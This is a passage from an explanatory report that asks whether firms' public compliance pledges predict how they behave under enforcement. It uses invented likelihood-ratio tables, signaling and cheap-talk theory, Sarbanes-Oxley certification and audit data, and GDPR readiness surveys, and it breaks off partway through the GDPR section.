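# Do firms' early compliance pledges predict how they behave once rules are enforced?

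## What an early compliance pledge is and how to test whether it predicts anything

An early compliance pledge is a firm's public statement that it complies, or will comply, with a rule or standard that nobody yet enforces against it. Firms made such pledges about their financial controls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and about personal data before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Since 2023, the developers of the most advanced AI systems have made them about safety. Regulators, investors and customers tend to treat a pledge as a forecast of how the firm will behave. Evidence can show whether such forecasts are accurate, but testing them is harder than it looks.

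### Kinds of statement, and when firms make them

A readiness claim is a firm's statement that it complies now or will by a stated date. Most readiness claims are survey answers or lines in a press release, and firms risk little if they are wrong. A signed certification is a readiness claim with an executive's signature, often with legal penalties for signing falsely. A promise of future conduct describes what the firm will do if some situation arises, such as an AI company's promise to hold back a model that fails a safety test. Nobody can check the promise until that situation arises. An admission, the opposite of a pledge, is a firm's public statement that it falls short. Admissions still belong in any test of pledges because firms rarely have a reason to invent them.

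Timing matters as much as wording. A legislature or regulator announces a rule, the rule takes effect, and later a regulator penalizes a firm heavily enough for other firms to notice. Readiness claims cluster between the announcement and the effective date. Certifications may start in the same period and then recur every quarter or year. Promises of future conduct often come before any rule exists.

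Years can pass between the date a rule takes legal effect and the date regulators seriously enforce it. EU countries had until May 2011 to pass laws requiring websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a visitor. In December 2020 the French data protection authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million for placing advertising cookies without consent. Smaller penalties had come earlier, but a firm that pledged compliance in 2011 could have ignored the rule for most of a decade with little penalty. A test of whether firms kept their pledges therefore needs to specify a date, because the answer when the rule takes effect may differ a good deal from the answer once large fines begin.

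### One hundred invented firms

Suppose 100 firms face a new rule. Before the deadline, some pledge to be ready, some say nothing and some admit they will fall short. After the deadline, someone other than the firms checks their conduct (an outside test) and finds that 40 comply.

| Statement before the deadline | Comply | Do not comply | Share that complies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
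| Pledges to be ready | 36 | 45 | 44% | 1.2 |
| Keeps quiet | 3 | 6 | 33% | 0.75 |
| Admits it will fall short | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.17 |
| All firms | 40 | 60 | 40% | |

The base rate is the share of all comparable firms that comply, regardless of what they have said. Here it is 40%, which is the sensible estimate of a firm's chance of complying before reading any of its statements.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a statement should move that guess. It is the share of compliant firms that make the statement divided by the share of non-compliant firms that do. Of the 40 compliant firms, 36 (90%) pledged, as did 45 of the 60 others (75%), so the ratio is 90/75, or 1.2. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 40 to 60 by 1.2 gives 48 to 60, so the pledge raises the estimate only from 40% to 44%. An admission lowers it from 40% to 10%. A pledge can also have a ratio below 1, for instance if a privacy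 seal attracts mainly the firms that most need to look trustworthy, which economists call adverse selection.

People often confuse two further properties, calibration and discrimination. Pledges are well calibrated if the share of firms that say they will comply matches the share that do. In the table, 81 firms pledged and 40 complied, so calibration is poor. Pledges discriminate if firms that claim more readiness comply more often than firms that claim less. Here they discriminate a little, since 44% of the firms claiming the most readiness complied, compared with 33% and 10% in the groups claiming less.

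Either property can exist without the other. If only 40 of the 100 firms pledge and 40 comply, calibration is perfect. But if 16 of the firms that comply had pledged and 24 had not, the compliance rate is 40% in both groups (16 of 40 and 24 of 60), so knowing whether a firm pledged does not help predict whether it will comply.

If all 100 firms pledge, compliant and non-compliant firms make the statement equally often, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate for any one firm stays at 40%, however earnest its wording. Pressure on every firm to pledge also removes the ten admissions of a shortfall, which provided most of the useful information in the table.

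In real cases, people can disagree about the base rate. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) contrasted evidence about the particular case with evidence about how similar cases turned out, and found that people rely heavily on the first kind even when it is scanty and unreliable. Their remedy starts with choosing a reference class. For a new book, that class might be the author's earlier books, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. A broader class supplies better statistics but resembles the case less closely. For a firm under a new rule, the class might be every firm the rule covers, firms of its size or its own past record. They also advised forecasters to stay closer to the class average when the outcome is less predictable. A likelihood ratio close to 1 likewise keeps the estimate near the base rate.

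### What could make a pledge informative

The 1.2 above is made up. What would push the real figure up or down is a matter of theory, and the theories disagree.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer could learn an applicant's ability from education alone. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. A unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the abler group one half, and it teaches neither group anything. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, while an abler worker nets 1 or 2 − *y\**/2. Only the abler workers get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1 and 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which holds for any *y\** between 1 and 2. The employer can then infer ability from education without error.

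A pledge could signal a firm's readiness to customers in the way that education signals a worker's ability to an employer. It separates ready firms from unready ones only if making it costs an unready firm more than the extra business is worth, and costs a ready firm less than that. A press release doesn't meet this condition, because both kinds of firm can issue one at the same cost. A certification that exposes an executive to prosecution comes closer, because the expected penalty falls mainly on firms with violations to find.

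Spence's model also has a stable outcome in which everyone acquires the education and the employer learns nothing. This happens when the hurdle is low, which means any *y\** below 0.5 if half the workers are weak. Nobody gains by dropping out, because an applicant without the education looks weak. Universal pledging can persist for the same reason. However, Spence had in mind people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signals. A large company that pledges every year has such a reputation and may want to protect it.

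Most pledges, though, cost firms almost nothing. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can still be informative. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability but the employer does not. The employer can believe her if she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, her claim to be able is worthless. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general result that no equilibrium is informative when the speaker always wants the same response.

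A firm usually wants its regulator to leave it alone whether or not the firm complies, so it has less reason to be candid than a supplier addressing a business customer. The customer will build on the supplier's systems and suffer publicly if they fail.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between full candor and none, where the speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat rosier than the truth. Exact claims are not credible in this case, because if the listener discounts them by a fixed amount, the speaker will inflate them by that much more. But a speaker limited to a few broad bands may choose the true one, because claiming the next band up could make the listener believe more than the speaker wants. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the talk. Surprisingly, this implies that a pledge of "mostly ready" may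 deserve more belief than one of "94% complete". The theory may also be too pessimistic, since Farrell and Rabin concede that people do not seem to lie as much as it implies they should.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations gain legitimacy by adopting the structures society expects of them, whether or not those structures help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work, organizations usually resort to decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper while leaving daily practice unchanged. Managers then keep inspection to a minimum because it would expose the gap, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies often go along. Meyer and Rowan also considered promises of reform, but thought them only a partial solution because an organization that promises to reform admits that it is currently deficient.

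None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan call the displays of good faith "in no way fraudulent", and the people who make them often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. On this account, a pledge should predict well whether a policy, a compliance officer and a training course will appear, but should predict conduct poorly. The gap between pledge and conduct should be widest where outsiders find the work hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test and reported no measurements.

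The remaining possibility is that firms mean what they pledge but underestimate the work. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy and noted that people often make it even when they are penalized for underestimating time or cost. It happens partly because people who think through a plan step by step do not notice how the risks of delay compound. If a compliance project has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

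Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. Yet forecasts and results correlated at 0.77, so students who named later dates tended to finish later. The forecasts were poorly calibrated but discriminated well between students, and no deceit was involved. An observer who added three weeks to every forecast would have been about right on average.

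Findings about students may not apply to firms, but an older study that Buehler and colleagues cite found that professional engineers also consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces this error and paying them for speed increases it. A firm whose customers are pressing it to be ready early is closer to being paid for speed. Hard deadlines reduce delays, though. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported finishing about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due. An over-optimistic firm may therefore still meet a deadline that regulators enforce but miss one that they do not.

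All of these mechanisms can be at work in one industry, or in one firm, but they leave different traces:

- If cheap talk dominates, ready and unready firms pledge at about the same rate.
- If over-optimism does, pledgers miss their dates and then arrive, roughly in the order they forecast.
- Under decoupling the paperwork arrives on time, and practice lags with no tendency to catch up until somebody inspects.
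- Costly signaling implies that likelihood ratios rise with the price of a false statement, so that under the same rule a signed certification should predict more than a survey answer.

### Revealing what a firm would do, or changing it

If pledgers comply more often than other firms, they may have pledged because they were going to comply anyway, and the pledge was evidence of that. Or the pledge may have changed their behavior by making it embarrassing or expensive to back out.

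Political scientists have debated the same problem with treaties. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In yearly records on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in place in 350 of 1,354 cases (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). But the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before countries signed, and the Fund tended to urge countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein likens comparing signatories with non-signatories to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. After a statistical correction for unobserved traits that led countries to sign, von Stein concluded that the commitment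 had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed von Stein's method and logic. Simmons had earlier estimated the treaty's effect at up to 27 percentage points, while von Stein's model gave an estimate of 13. Simmons and Hopkins found that correcting for selection, with the other modeling choices held constant, lowered the estimate only from 16.4 points to 12.9. They attributed most of the remaining difference to unrelated choices, such as how to handle time. They also objected that a commitment can screen and constrain at once. A government that expects to sign may change its behavior beforehand because its reputation will soon be at stake, in which case the early improvement is an effect of the treaty.

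That last argument also applies to firms. A company that spends six months repairing its systems so that it can pledge without embarrassment has changed because of the pledge, but a before-and-after comparison that starts on the day of the announcement will miss that change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, that compliance with treaties may be high because states write treaties that ask little of them. The same warning applies to companies, which often draft their own pledges, and keeping a pledge that required nothing new is weak evidence of anything.

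An investor who only wants to know which firms will comply can use a pledge even if it doesn't change their conduct, but a government deciding whether to collect pledges needs them to change conduct. Pledges help distinguish firms that will comply from those that won't only while firms are free to refuse. Once officials pressure every company to sign, any remaining value has to come from changed behavior.

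### Three ways of measuring the outcome

Each of these tests needs a record of what firms did. Researchers get that record by asking firms, reading what firms publish, or checking conduct from outside, and figures from different methods are not interchangeable.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier models of direct communication into those where speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and cheap talk models, where they can do both. Disclosure resembles the first kind and self-report resembles the second, though real firms fall in between because false documents and false answers both carry some risk.

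Self-reporting can make a pledge look more predictive than it is. Suppose the outside test of the 100 firms is replaced with a survey a year later. All 40 compliant firms report that they comply, but so do 35 of the 45 non-compliant pledgers, who have already claimed as much in public, and 2 of the 15 other non-compliant firms. As a result, 71 of the 81 pledgers (88%) appear to comply, against 6 of the 19 other firms (32%). The apparent base rate rises from 40% to 77% and the likelihood ratio of a pledge from 1.2 to about 2.1, although no firm has behaved differently, because the survey partly measures whether firms repeat their earlier claims.

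Disclosure is harder to fake entirely, because a policy or filing either exists or doesn't. But firms choose what to leave out, and a missing document may mean that a firm broke the rules or that it complies without publicizing it. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a decoupled firm, whose practices don't match its formal policies, will also look most compliant in its documents.

Outside tests come closest to measuring what firms actually do, but they too miss things. An auditor checks only a sample. A researcher's software can record which cookies a website sets but cannot follow the data once it reaches the company's servers. Regulators often inspect firms they already suspect, so the failure rate among inspected firms can overstate the rate among all firms. Testers may also disagree about whether the same firm passes.

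Firms in two industries could therefore behave identically even if a survey finds 77% compliance in one and an outside test finds 40% in the other. It is safer to compare pledgers with non-pledgers on the same test at the same date. When only self-reports are available, the compliance rate is better read as roughly an upper limit on actual compliance.

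## Sarbanes-Oxley: executives' certifications before the control audits

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other US companies. From August of that year, chief executives and finance chiefs had to sign a quarterly statement on whether certain controls at their company worked, which no outsider had to check. From November 2004, auditors examined closely related controls at larger companies and published their conclusions. Researchers could then compare what executives had signed with what the same company reported under audit a few months later.

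### What executives signed and what auditors checked

The controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as reconciling ledgers or preventing whoever records a payment from also approving it. A material weakness is a gap in these procedures that could let a large error through. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) quotes the 2004 auditing standard, which set the threshold at "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement would escape prevention or detection. Regulators later changed this wording to a "reasonable possibility". A Securities and Exchange Commission rule, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), bars managers who find even one material weakness from calling the company's control over financial reporting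 effective.

Section 302 of the act requires the two executives to certify each quarterly and annual report and to state whether they conclude that the company's controls are effective. Benoit (2006) points out in *The Lord & Benoit Report* that the company needs no supporting documents or independent examination. In General Electric's filings for 2005, the executives reported that controls were ineffective at the end of March, solely because of a weakness in accounting for hedges, and effective at the end of September.

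Section 404 requires managers to test the controls, keep evidence of the tests and publish their conclusion in a yearly report. At companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares, the auditor must also give an opinion, starting with financial years that ended on or after November 15, 2004. An unfavorable opinion is called adverse. Smaller companies began publishing their managers' yearly reports three years later. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for an auditor's opinion for them, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from it.

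The quarterly certifications were mandatory, and executives were personally liable for them. Under Section 906 of the act, an executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the requirements risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

If executives who risk prison still certify controls that do not work, a voluntary pledge that carries no penalty deserves even less belief. But a voluntary pledge can also be more informative, because the firm could have declined to make it. A firm that has to sign a certification reveals information only through its choice between "effective" and "not effective". Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore a closer match for pledges that every firm in an industry is expected to make than for pledges that firms can easily decline.

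### What happened when the first audits arrived

Before the audits, hardly any executives reported a problem. Compliance Week, a trade publication, published counts by the research firm Audit Analytics for companies with revenue above $10 million. In the last quarter of 2002, 27 of 4,853 companies reported ineffective controls. In 2003 the count was 99 of 5,333, or just under 2%. It reached 112 in the third quarter of 2004 and passed 400 in the fourth, just as the first companies came under audit.

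About 98% of companies reported effective controls in 2003, but only some 84% to 88% of the larger ones passed when auditors examined them. According to Accounting Today's *404 weakness disclosures to exceed 14 percent*, 363 of 2,963 larger companies, or about 12%, had received adverse opinions by mid-May 2005. Governance Intelligence's *Control issues* (2006) put the share at 16.2% of 3,894 opinions by March 2006, after late filers and companies with later year-ends had reported. The groups are not identical because the 2003 figure includes small companies, but companies' own reports were clearly too favorable.

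Three studies checked whether most of the companies that failed had earlier admitted problems. If they had, the poor calibration would matter less.

| Study | Companies with adverse reports | What counted as a warning | Share that warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass Lewis | 366 | Controls not certified as effective in the previous quarterly filing | 6% |
| Benoit | 586 | Controls reported as ineffective in the previous quarterly filing | 13% |
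| Hermanson and Ye | 451 | Any of the weaknesses disclosed in a filing during the financial year | 27% |

According to Compliance Week, Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, found that 94% of the companies that had failed their control audits by May 2, 2005 had certified effective controls a quarter earlier. The firm concluded that executives had been "using a rubber stamp". Benoit covered every larger company with a year-end up to November 2005 and found that 75 of the 586 failures had reported ineffective controls a quarter earlier, and 47 a year earlier. Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses Provide*, reported the highest figure.

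Most of the spread comes from how the studies defined a warning. Glass Lewis and Benoit counted only a formal conclusion, in one particular filing, that controls were ineffective, whereas Hermanson and Ye accepted the disclosure of any one weakness at any point in the year. Benoit found 20 companies that listed material weaknesses but called their controls effective in the same report, against the logic of the rule. Counting those 20 as warnings would raise Benoit's share from 13% to 16%. The samples also closed at different dates, and companies that filed late because of accounting trouble may have been more likely to have warned investors. Even under the broadest definition, nearly three quarters of the companies that failed the audit had given no warning.

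### How much a clean certification was worth

All three studies start from companies that failed, so they cannot give a likelihood ratio, which also requires knowing how often companies that passed had certified effective controls. *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina 2018), a doctoral dissertation at Florida International University, supplies that rate. It covers larger companies from 2004 to 2016 and counts each company once for each year it appears. A company that failed counts as having warned if at least one weakness in its yearly report had already appeared in a quarterly report that year.

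| Quarterly reports earlier in the year | Adverse yearly report | Clean yearly report | Total | Share adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted a material weakness | 253 | 325 | 578 | 44% |
| Admitted none | 893 | 27,663 | 28,556 | 3.1% |
| All | 1,146 | 27,988 | 29,134 | 3.9% |

Overall, 3.9% of the companies failed their control audits. Of the companies that passed, 98.8% had previously admitted no weakness, as had 77.9% of those that failed. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for a clean certification, close to the 1.2 of the invented pledge in the previous section. An investor holding 1,000 of these companies at random could expect about 39 to fail, compared with about 31 if all 1,000 had clean certifications.

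Admissions were much more informative. Among companies that failed, 22.1% had admitted a weakness earlier in the year, about 19 times the 1.2% rate among those that passed. Of the companies that made an admission, 44% later received an adverse report, compared with 3.9% of all companies. The other 56% may also have reported real weaknesses, because a company that finds a weakness in spring can fix it by December and earn a clean report. But companies made admissions in only 2% of cases, so an investor who relied on them would have missed more than three quarters of the failures.

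The table's first year, 2004, comes closest to testing pledges made before enforcement, because those quarterly reports came out before any auditor had given an opinion under the new rule. That year, 199 of 2,262 companies failed (8.8%). Of the 31 that had admitted a weakness, 23 failed. The failure rate among the rest was 7.9%, which gives a clean certification a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. This is below the 1.3 for the whole period, so executives' assurances were even less informative in the year when investors had no audit of controls to rely on.

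Belina's sample excludes foreign and financial companies, those with missing data, and those with assets below $1 million. It also excludes a small number that restated their accounts in the third quarter or disclosed a "significant deficiency", a milder flaw than a material weakness, in a quarterly report. The exclusion that most affects the result is that of companies with an adverse report in either of the two preceding years. These companies often have a known weakness still under repair, which they would mention in their quarterly reports, so including them would raise both the base rate and the share of failures that came with a warning. The table therefore describes companies failing for the first time in at least three years, which is when an investor most needs a warning.

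### Why so many failures came as a surprise

None of these figures proves that executives lied. Several innocent explanations are available, and the data can test most of them.

Executives and auditors were judging slightly different things. The quarterly certification covers "disclosure controls", the procedures that get information into a company's filings completely and on time, while the yearly audit covers control over financial reporting. The SEC saw "substantial overlap" between the two, but said a company could treat a rule that two people must sign each check as part of its financial control and leave it out of its disclosure controls. Compliance Week describes a filing in which Centerpoint Energy reported ineffective disclosure controls over gas transactions that had overstated its 2004 revenues and expenses by $511 million, but reported two paragraphs later that its control over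 financial reporting was fine. This difference matters more in the first year, because the SEC had let executives drop some references to financial control from their certifications until their first yearly report.

At the end of the financial year, executives assess financial control and disclosure controls as of the same date. In Benoit's data, 539 of the 586 companies that reported ineffective financial control also reported ineffective disclosure controls, which suggests that the two standards differ little in practice. Their legal wording can therefore hardly explain why only 75 of these companies had reported ineffective disclosure controls a quarter earlier.

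Executives may not have known about the weaknesses when they signed. The SEC had proposed a full evaluation of financial controls every quarter, but 21 of the 25 commenters on that point objected, many because of the cost, and it settled for a quarterly review of significant changes. David Richards, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told Compliance Week that a weakness might not surface until the more detailed yearly work. Benoit thought most companies that failed had been well aware a quarter earlier that they might, but offered no data on what they knew. If nobody had looked for weaknesses, the executives signed in good faith, but investors still learned only that nobody had found a problem, not whether the controls worked.

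The weaknesses that took investors by surprise were mostly of a kind that develops slowly. Some may have been new, because some controls operate only at the end of the year, and a change of accounting system in the autumn can create a problem that did not exist in the summer. But in Belina's data, 89% of the larger companies that failed without warning had problems with accounting documentation, policies or procedures, and 46% had too few accounting staff or poorly trained ones. Staffing problems like these usually take more than three months to develop. About 61% of these companies also had large or numerous adjustments by the auditor or at year-end, which fits late discovery, but so did 56% of the companies that had warned, and the difference is not statistically significant.

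Another explanation is that managers saw the flaws but judged them minor, and auditors then overruled them. Smaller companies help to test this, because their auditors give no opinion on controls and managers make both the quarterly and yearly assessments. Between 2007 and 2016, 744 of 7,493 yearly reports by smaller companies were adverse, and 575 of those (77%) came without warning, compared with 78% at larger companies. A clean certification was also about as informative as at larger companies, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, while an admission was about 11 times as common among companies that failed as among those that passed. Strict auditors of controls therefore cannot be the main cause of the surprises, which are about as frequent without them. The comparison is imperfect because auditors still check these companies' accounts and can press managers to concede a weakness.

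The remaining explanation is inexperience. Tim Leech, a compliance consultant, told Compliance Week in 2006 that "rampant confusion" persisted about the two sets of controls, and Mark Cheffers of Audit Analytics expected disclosure to improve as companies learned. If inexperience was the cause, surprises should have become less common. At larger companies, their share of failures fell from 88% in 2004 to 59% in 2008, which is consistent with learning, but it was back up to 92% in 2011. In 2016 it was 78%, the same as in 2005. Some of the variation is noise, since only 32 companies in the sample failed in 2008.

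An earlier study by Munsif, Raghunandan and Rama (2013) found that the share of failing smaller companies that gave a warning rose from 20% in 2007 to 56% in 2008. Belina's sample has the same 20% for 2007 but only 15% for 2008, most likely because Belina removed companies that had failed the year before. A company that failed in 2007 had to discuss its repairs in its 2008 quarterly reports, so if it failed again, it counted as having given a warning even if it had become no more candid. Much of the general rise in admissions after 2004 may also come from companies reporting on earlier failures. Audit Analytics' *Ineffective Disclosure Controls, 2005-2015* shows that among the roughly 3,000 large companies in the Russell 3000 index, the number reporting ineffective controls fell to 104 in 2010 and then rose to 261 in 2015, in step with adverse yearly reports. In 2015 at least 50 companies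 disclosed a weakness before their adverse report, so the quarterly statements sometimes gave advance warning.

The best-supported explanation is that executives signed after a light review, and in most cases a weakness became public only once somebody had to document and test the controls. Of the possible explanations, this one gives the least reason to treat certifications as forecasts. According to Leech, companies had widely ignored parts of Section 302 because there was "no policeman per se".

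### What the auditors missed

The yearly reports used so far to judge the quarterly ones are a flawed standard. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct published accounts and that, in hindsight, had material weaknesses when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness in their original yearly reports, and that share was falling over time. At the rest, managers and auditors had declared the controls effective. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a 2023 study with nearly the same result. Of companies that later restated their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion during the misstated period or the year before.

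Rice and Weber caution that companies that restate may not be typical. Auditors may catch a larger share of weaknesses at other companies, because a weakness caught early is less likely to lead to misstated accounts. Still, the 32.4% allows a rough stress test of Belina's table. If audits caught only that share of all weaknesses, and every company with a missed weakness had also certified effective controls during the year, the true number of failures would be about 3,540 instead of 1,146, and the base rate about 12%. A clean certification would lower the risk only to 11.5%, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1. Audit errors therefore probably make certifications look more informative than they were.

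Another complaint about the audit is that it measures procedure when investors care about accurate accounts. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment of the auditor's opinion was overdue and that accurate reporting should come first again. But adverse opinions do predict some of the harm that the law was meant to prevent. *Much criticized though it has been* (American Accounting Association, 2017) summarizes a study by Ege, Donelson and McInnis that followed about 14,000 auditors' opinions for three years each. Companies with material weaknesses later turned out to have committed fraud 80% to 90% more often than companies in general. Of 127 frauds that came to light, 36, or just over a quarter, followed an auditor's report of a weakness.

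### Who paid for a false certification

On paper, the law penalized certifying controls that did not work. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) looked for evidence that anyone had faced consequences. According to Belina's summary, they examined 659 restatements, 134 of them by companies that had reported control weaknesses beforehand. They found no sign that companies, managers or auditors were more likely to be penalized for failing to report a weakness. Class-action lawsuits and the replacement of managers and auditors were all more likely where the company *had* reported one. *SOX 404 Research Study* (UConn School of Business, 2015) relays the conclusion that the requirements may penalize companies that reveal problems. One plausible reason is that disclosing a weakness shows that managers knew about it, which helps anyone who wants to sue them. The finding concerns the yearly reports, but the incentive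 not to disclose is probably similar for the quarterly ones.

Belina found that larger companies that failed their control audits were about equally likely to dismiss their auditor or lose their finance chief whether or not they had warned investors. Shareholders voted against reappointing the auditor more often when there had been no warning. But companies that had warned investors paid higher audit fees than those that had not, which Belina suggests is one reason failures without warning remained so common.

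Because prosecutors rarely impose Section 906's penalty, it does little to deter false certifications, although it seemed to make certification a costly signal of the kind Spence described. If admitting a weakness leads to lawsuits and dismissals, a clean certification becomes the safer choice for sound and unsound companies alike. The same risks help explain why admissions were so informative, since few executives would accept them without a real weakness to report.

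Hermanson and Ye found that companies were more likely to warn of weaknesses when these were severe or numerous, when the company had restated its accounts before, when its auditor was more independent and worked harder, and when it had changed its finance chief. Warnings were less likely when the chief executive also chaired the board and when the company went on to raise money by selling shares, even though buyers of those shares had the most use for a candid certification. Rice and Weber found a similar pattern in the yearly reports. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, or used one of the biggest audit firms. Companies that had recently changed management were more likely to report one, possibly because new managers can blame their predecessors.

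### Companies that paid for an audit they could have skipped

Smaller companies never had to obtain an auditor's opinion on their controls, but a few did so anyway. Their choice is the nearest thing in this episode to a voluntary, costly pledge. According to GAO's *Auditor Attestation on Internal Controls* (2013), the opinion cost companies worth less than $10 billion about $350,000 on average in 2012, and companies that sought it risked failing publicly.

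Eighty of the 6,333 exempt companies volunteered in 2005, and the number peaked in 2009 at 435 of 6,285, or 6.9%. GAO found that an average of 7.5% of volunteers restated their accounts each year from 2005 to 2011, against 8.9% of other exempt companies. Pooling the years gives 6.6% against 8.9%. On the pooled figures, companies that did not restate were about 1.4 times as likely to have volunteered as those that did. That ratio is surprisingly low for such an expensive signal, though it is not strictly comparable with Belina's because the outcomes differ.

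The gap may understate the signal. Auditors who test controls may uncover old errors, which adds restatements at the companies that volunteered for the audits. Some volunteers were also preparing early because they expected the SEC to end the exemption, rather than signaling. Other facts suggest that the gap overstates the signal. Companies that can afford an optional audit probably had better accounting to begin with, in which case the audit revealed that quality but didn't create it. And in 2011, the first full year after Congress made the exemption permanent, the gap disappeared, with 7.7% of volunteers and 7.6% of the others restating, though the volunteers' figure is based on only 23 restatements.

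GAO also cites a 2009 Audit Analytics comparison that isolates the auditor's contribution more directly, because it covered only companies that said their controls were effective. The restatement rate was 46% higher among companies without an auditor's opinion on those controls than among companies with one. Companies without an auditor's opinion also tend to be smaller, which could account for part of the difference.

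Investors appear to have valued the audit. Brown, Elayan and colleagues (2016) studied share prices when the SEC announced in November 2009 that smaller companies would be exempt from it. Prices fell on average, and most of the loss was at companies that had not volunteered for an audit. These companies had not shown that they would submit to one, as the volunteers had, so their shareholders could no longer expect it.

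In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption from the control audit to companies with up to $700 million in publicly held shares if their annual revenue is below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, found that the newly exempt companies rarely bought the audit voluntarily. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about a company from its decision to decline the audit, just as they learn little from a certification of effective controls when nearly every company makes one. The study also found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts compared with companies just above the revenue limit. That finding rests partly on the number of material weaknesses reported, which depends on managers' candor when no auditor gives an opinion. But misstatements and unusual accounting entries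 did not increase either.

Research on the older exemption for small companies was more critical. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimates that operating performance was $719 million weaker at companies that misreported their controls and left the problems unrepaired, and that the misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in market value. Shareholders of all exempt companies shared the savings, but only shareholders of the misreporting companies bore the costs.

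The SEC has since proposed a broader exemption. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's opinion on their controls would no longer need one. Investors in those companies would have to rely on the managers' own reports unless the company chose to pay for an audit of its controls.

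## GDPR: readiness surveys before May 2018 and compliance afterwards

In the two years before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, consultancies, law firms and software vendors asked thousands of companies whether they would be ready. Executives risked very little by saying yes. Unlike those who certified financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley, they signed no legal document, and the published reports gave only totals.

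### What the law required

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 but delayed enforcement until May 25, 2018, to give companies time to prepare. The law covers organizations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior. A company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to process personal data, and it must limit how much it processes. It must report serious data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. When people ask to see, correct, erase or transfer their data, the company normally has a month to respond. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

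Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) report in *Privacy & market concentration* that the national regulators who enforce the GDPR issued few fines in 2018, and that 21 of 30 said in a later survey that they lacked staff, money or technical resources. France fined Google €50 million in early 2019. The surveys discussed here therefore mostly compare what companies expected before the deadline with what they reported while enforcement was light.

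### What companies forecast

Paul Hastings' *Fortune and FTSE Companies Underestimate GDPR Compliance by May 2018* reports a mid-2017 survey of 200 general counsel and chief security officers, half at Fortune 500 companies in the US and half at FTSE 350 companies in the UK. 98% of the American companies and 94% of the British ones considered themselves on track to comply, but only 43% of the 200 were setting up an internal task force.

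Forecasts became more cautious as the deadline approached. In a survey by the research company Ponemon Institute, sponsored by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, 52% of companies expected to comply on time, 40% expected to comply later, and 8% did not know when they would comply.

In March and April 2018, the consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Its *Championing Data Protection and Privacy* (2019) reports that 78% of them had expected to comply by the time the law took effect. But Capgemini announced the survey's results in May 2018 with a press release titled *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018).

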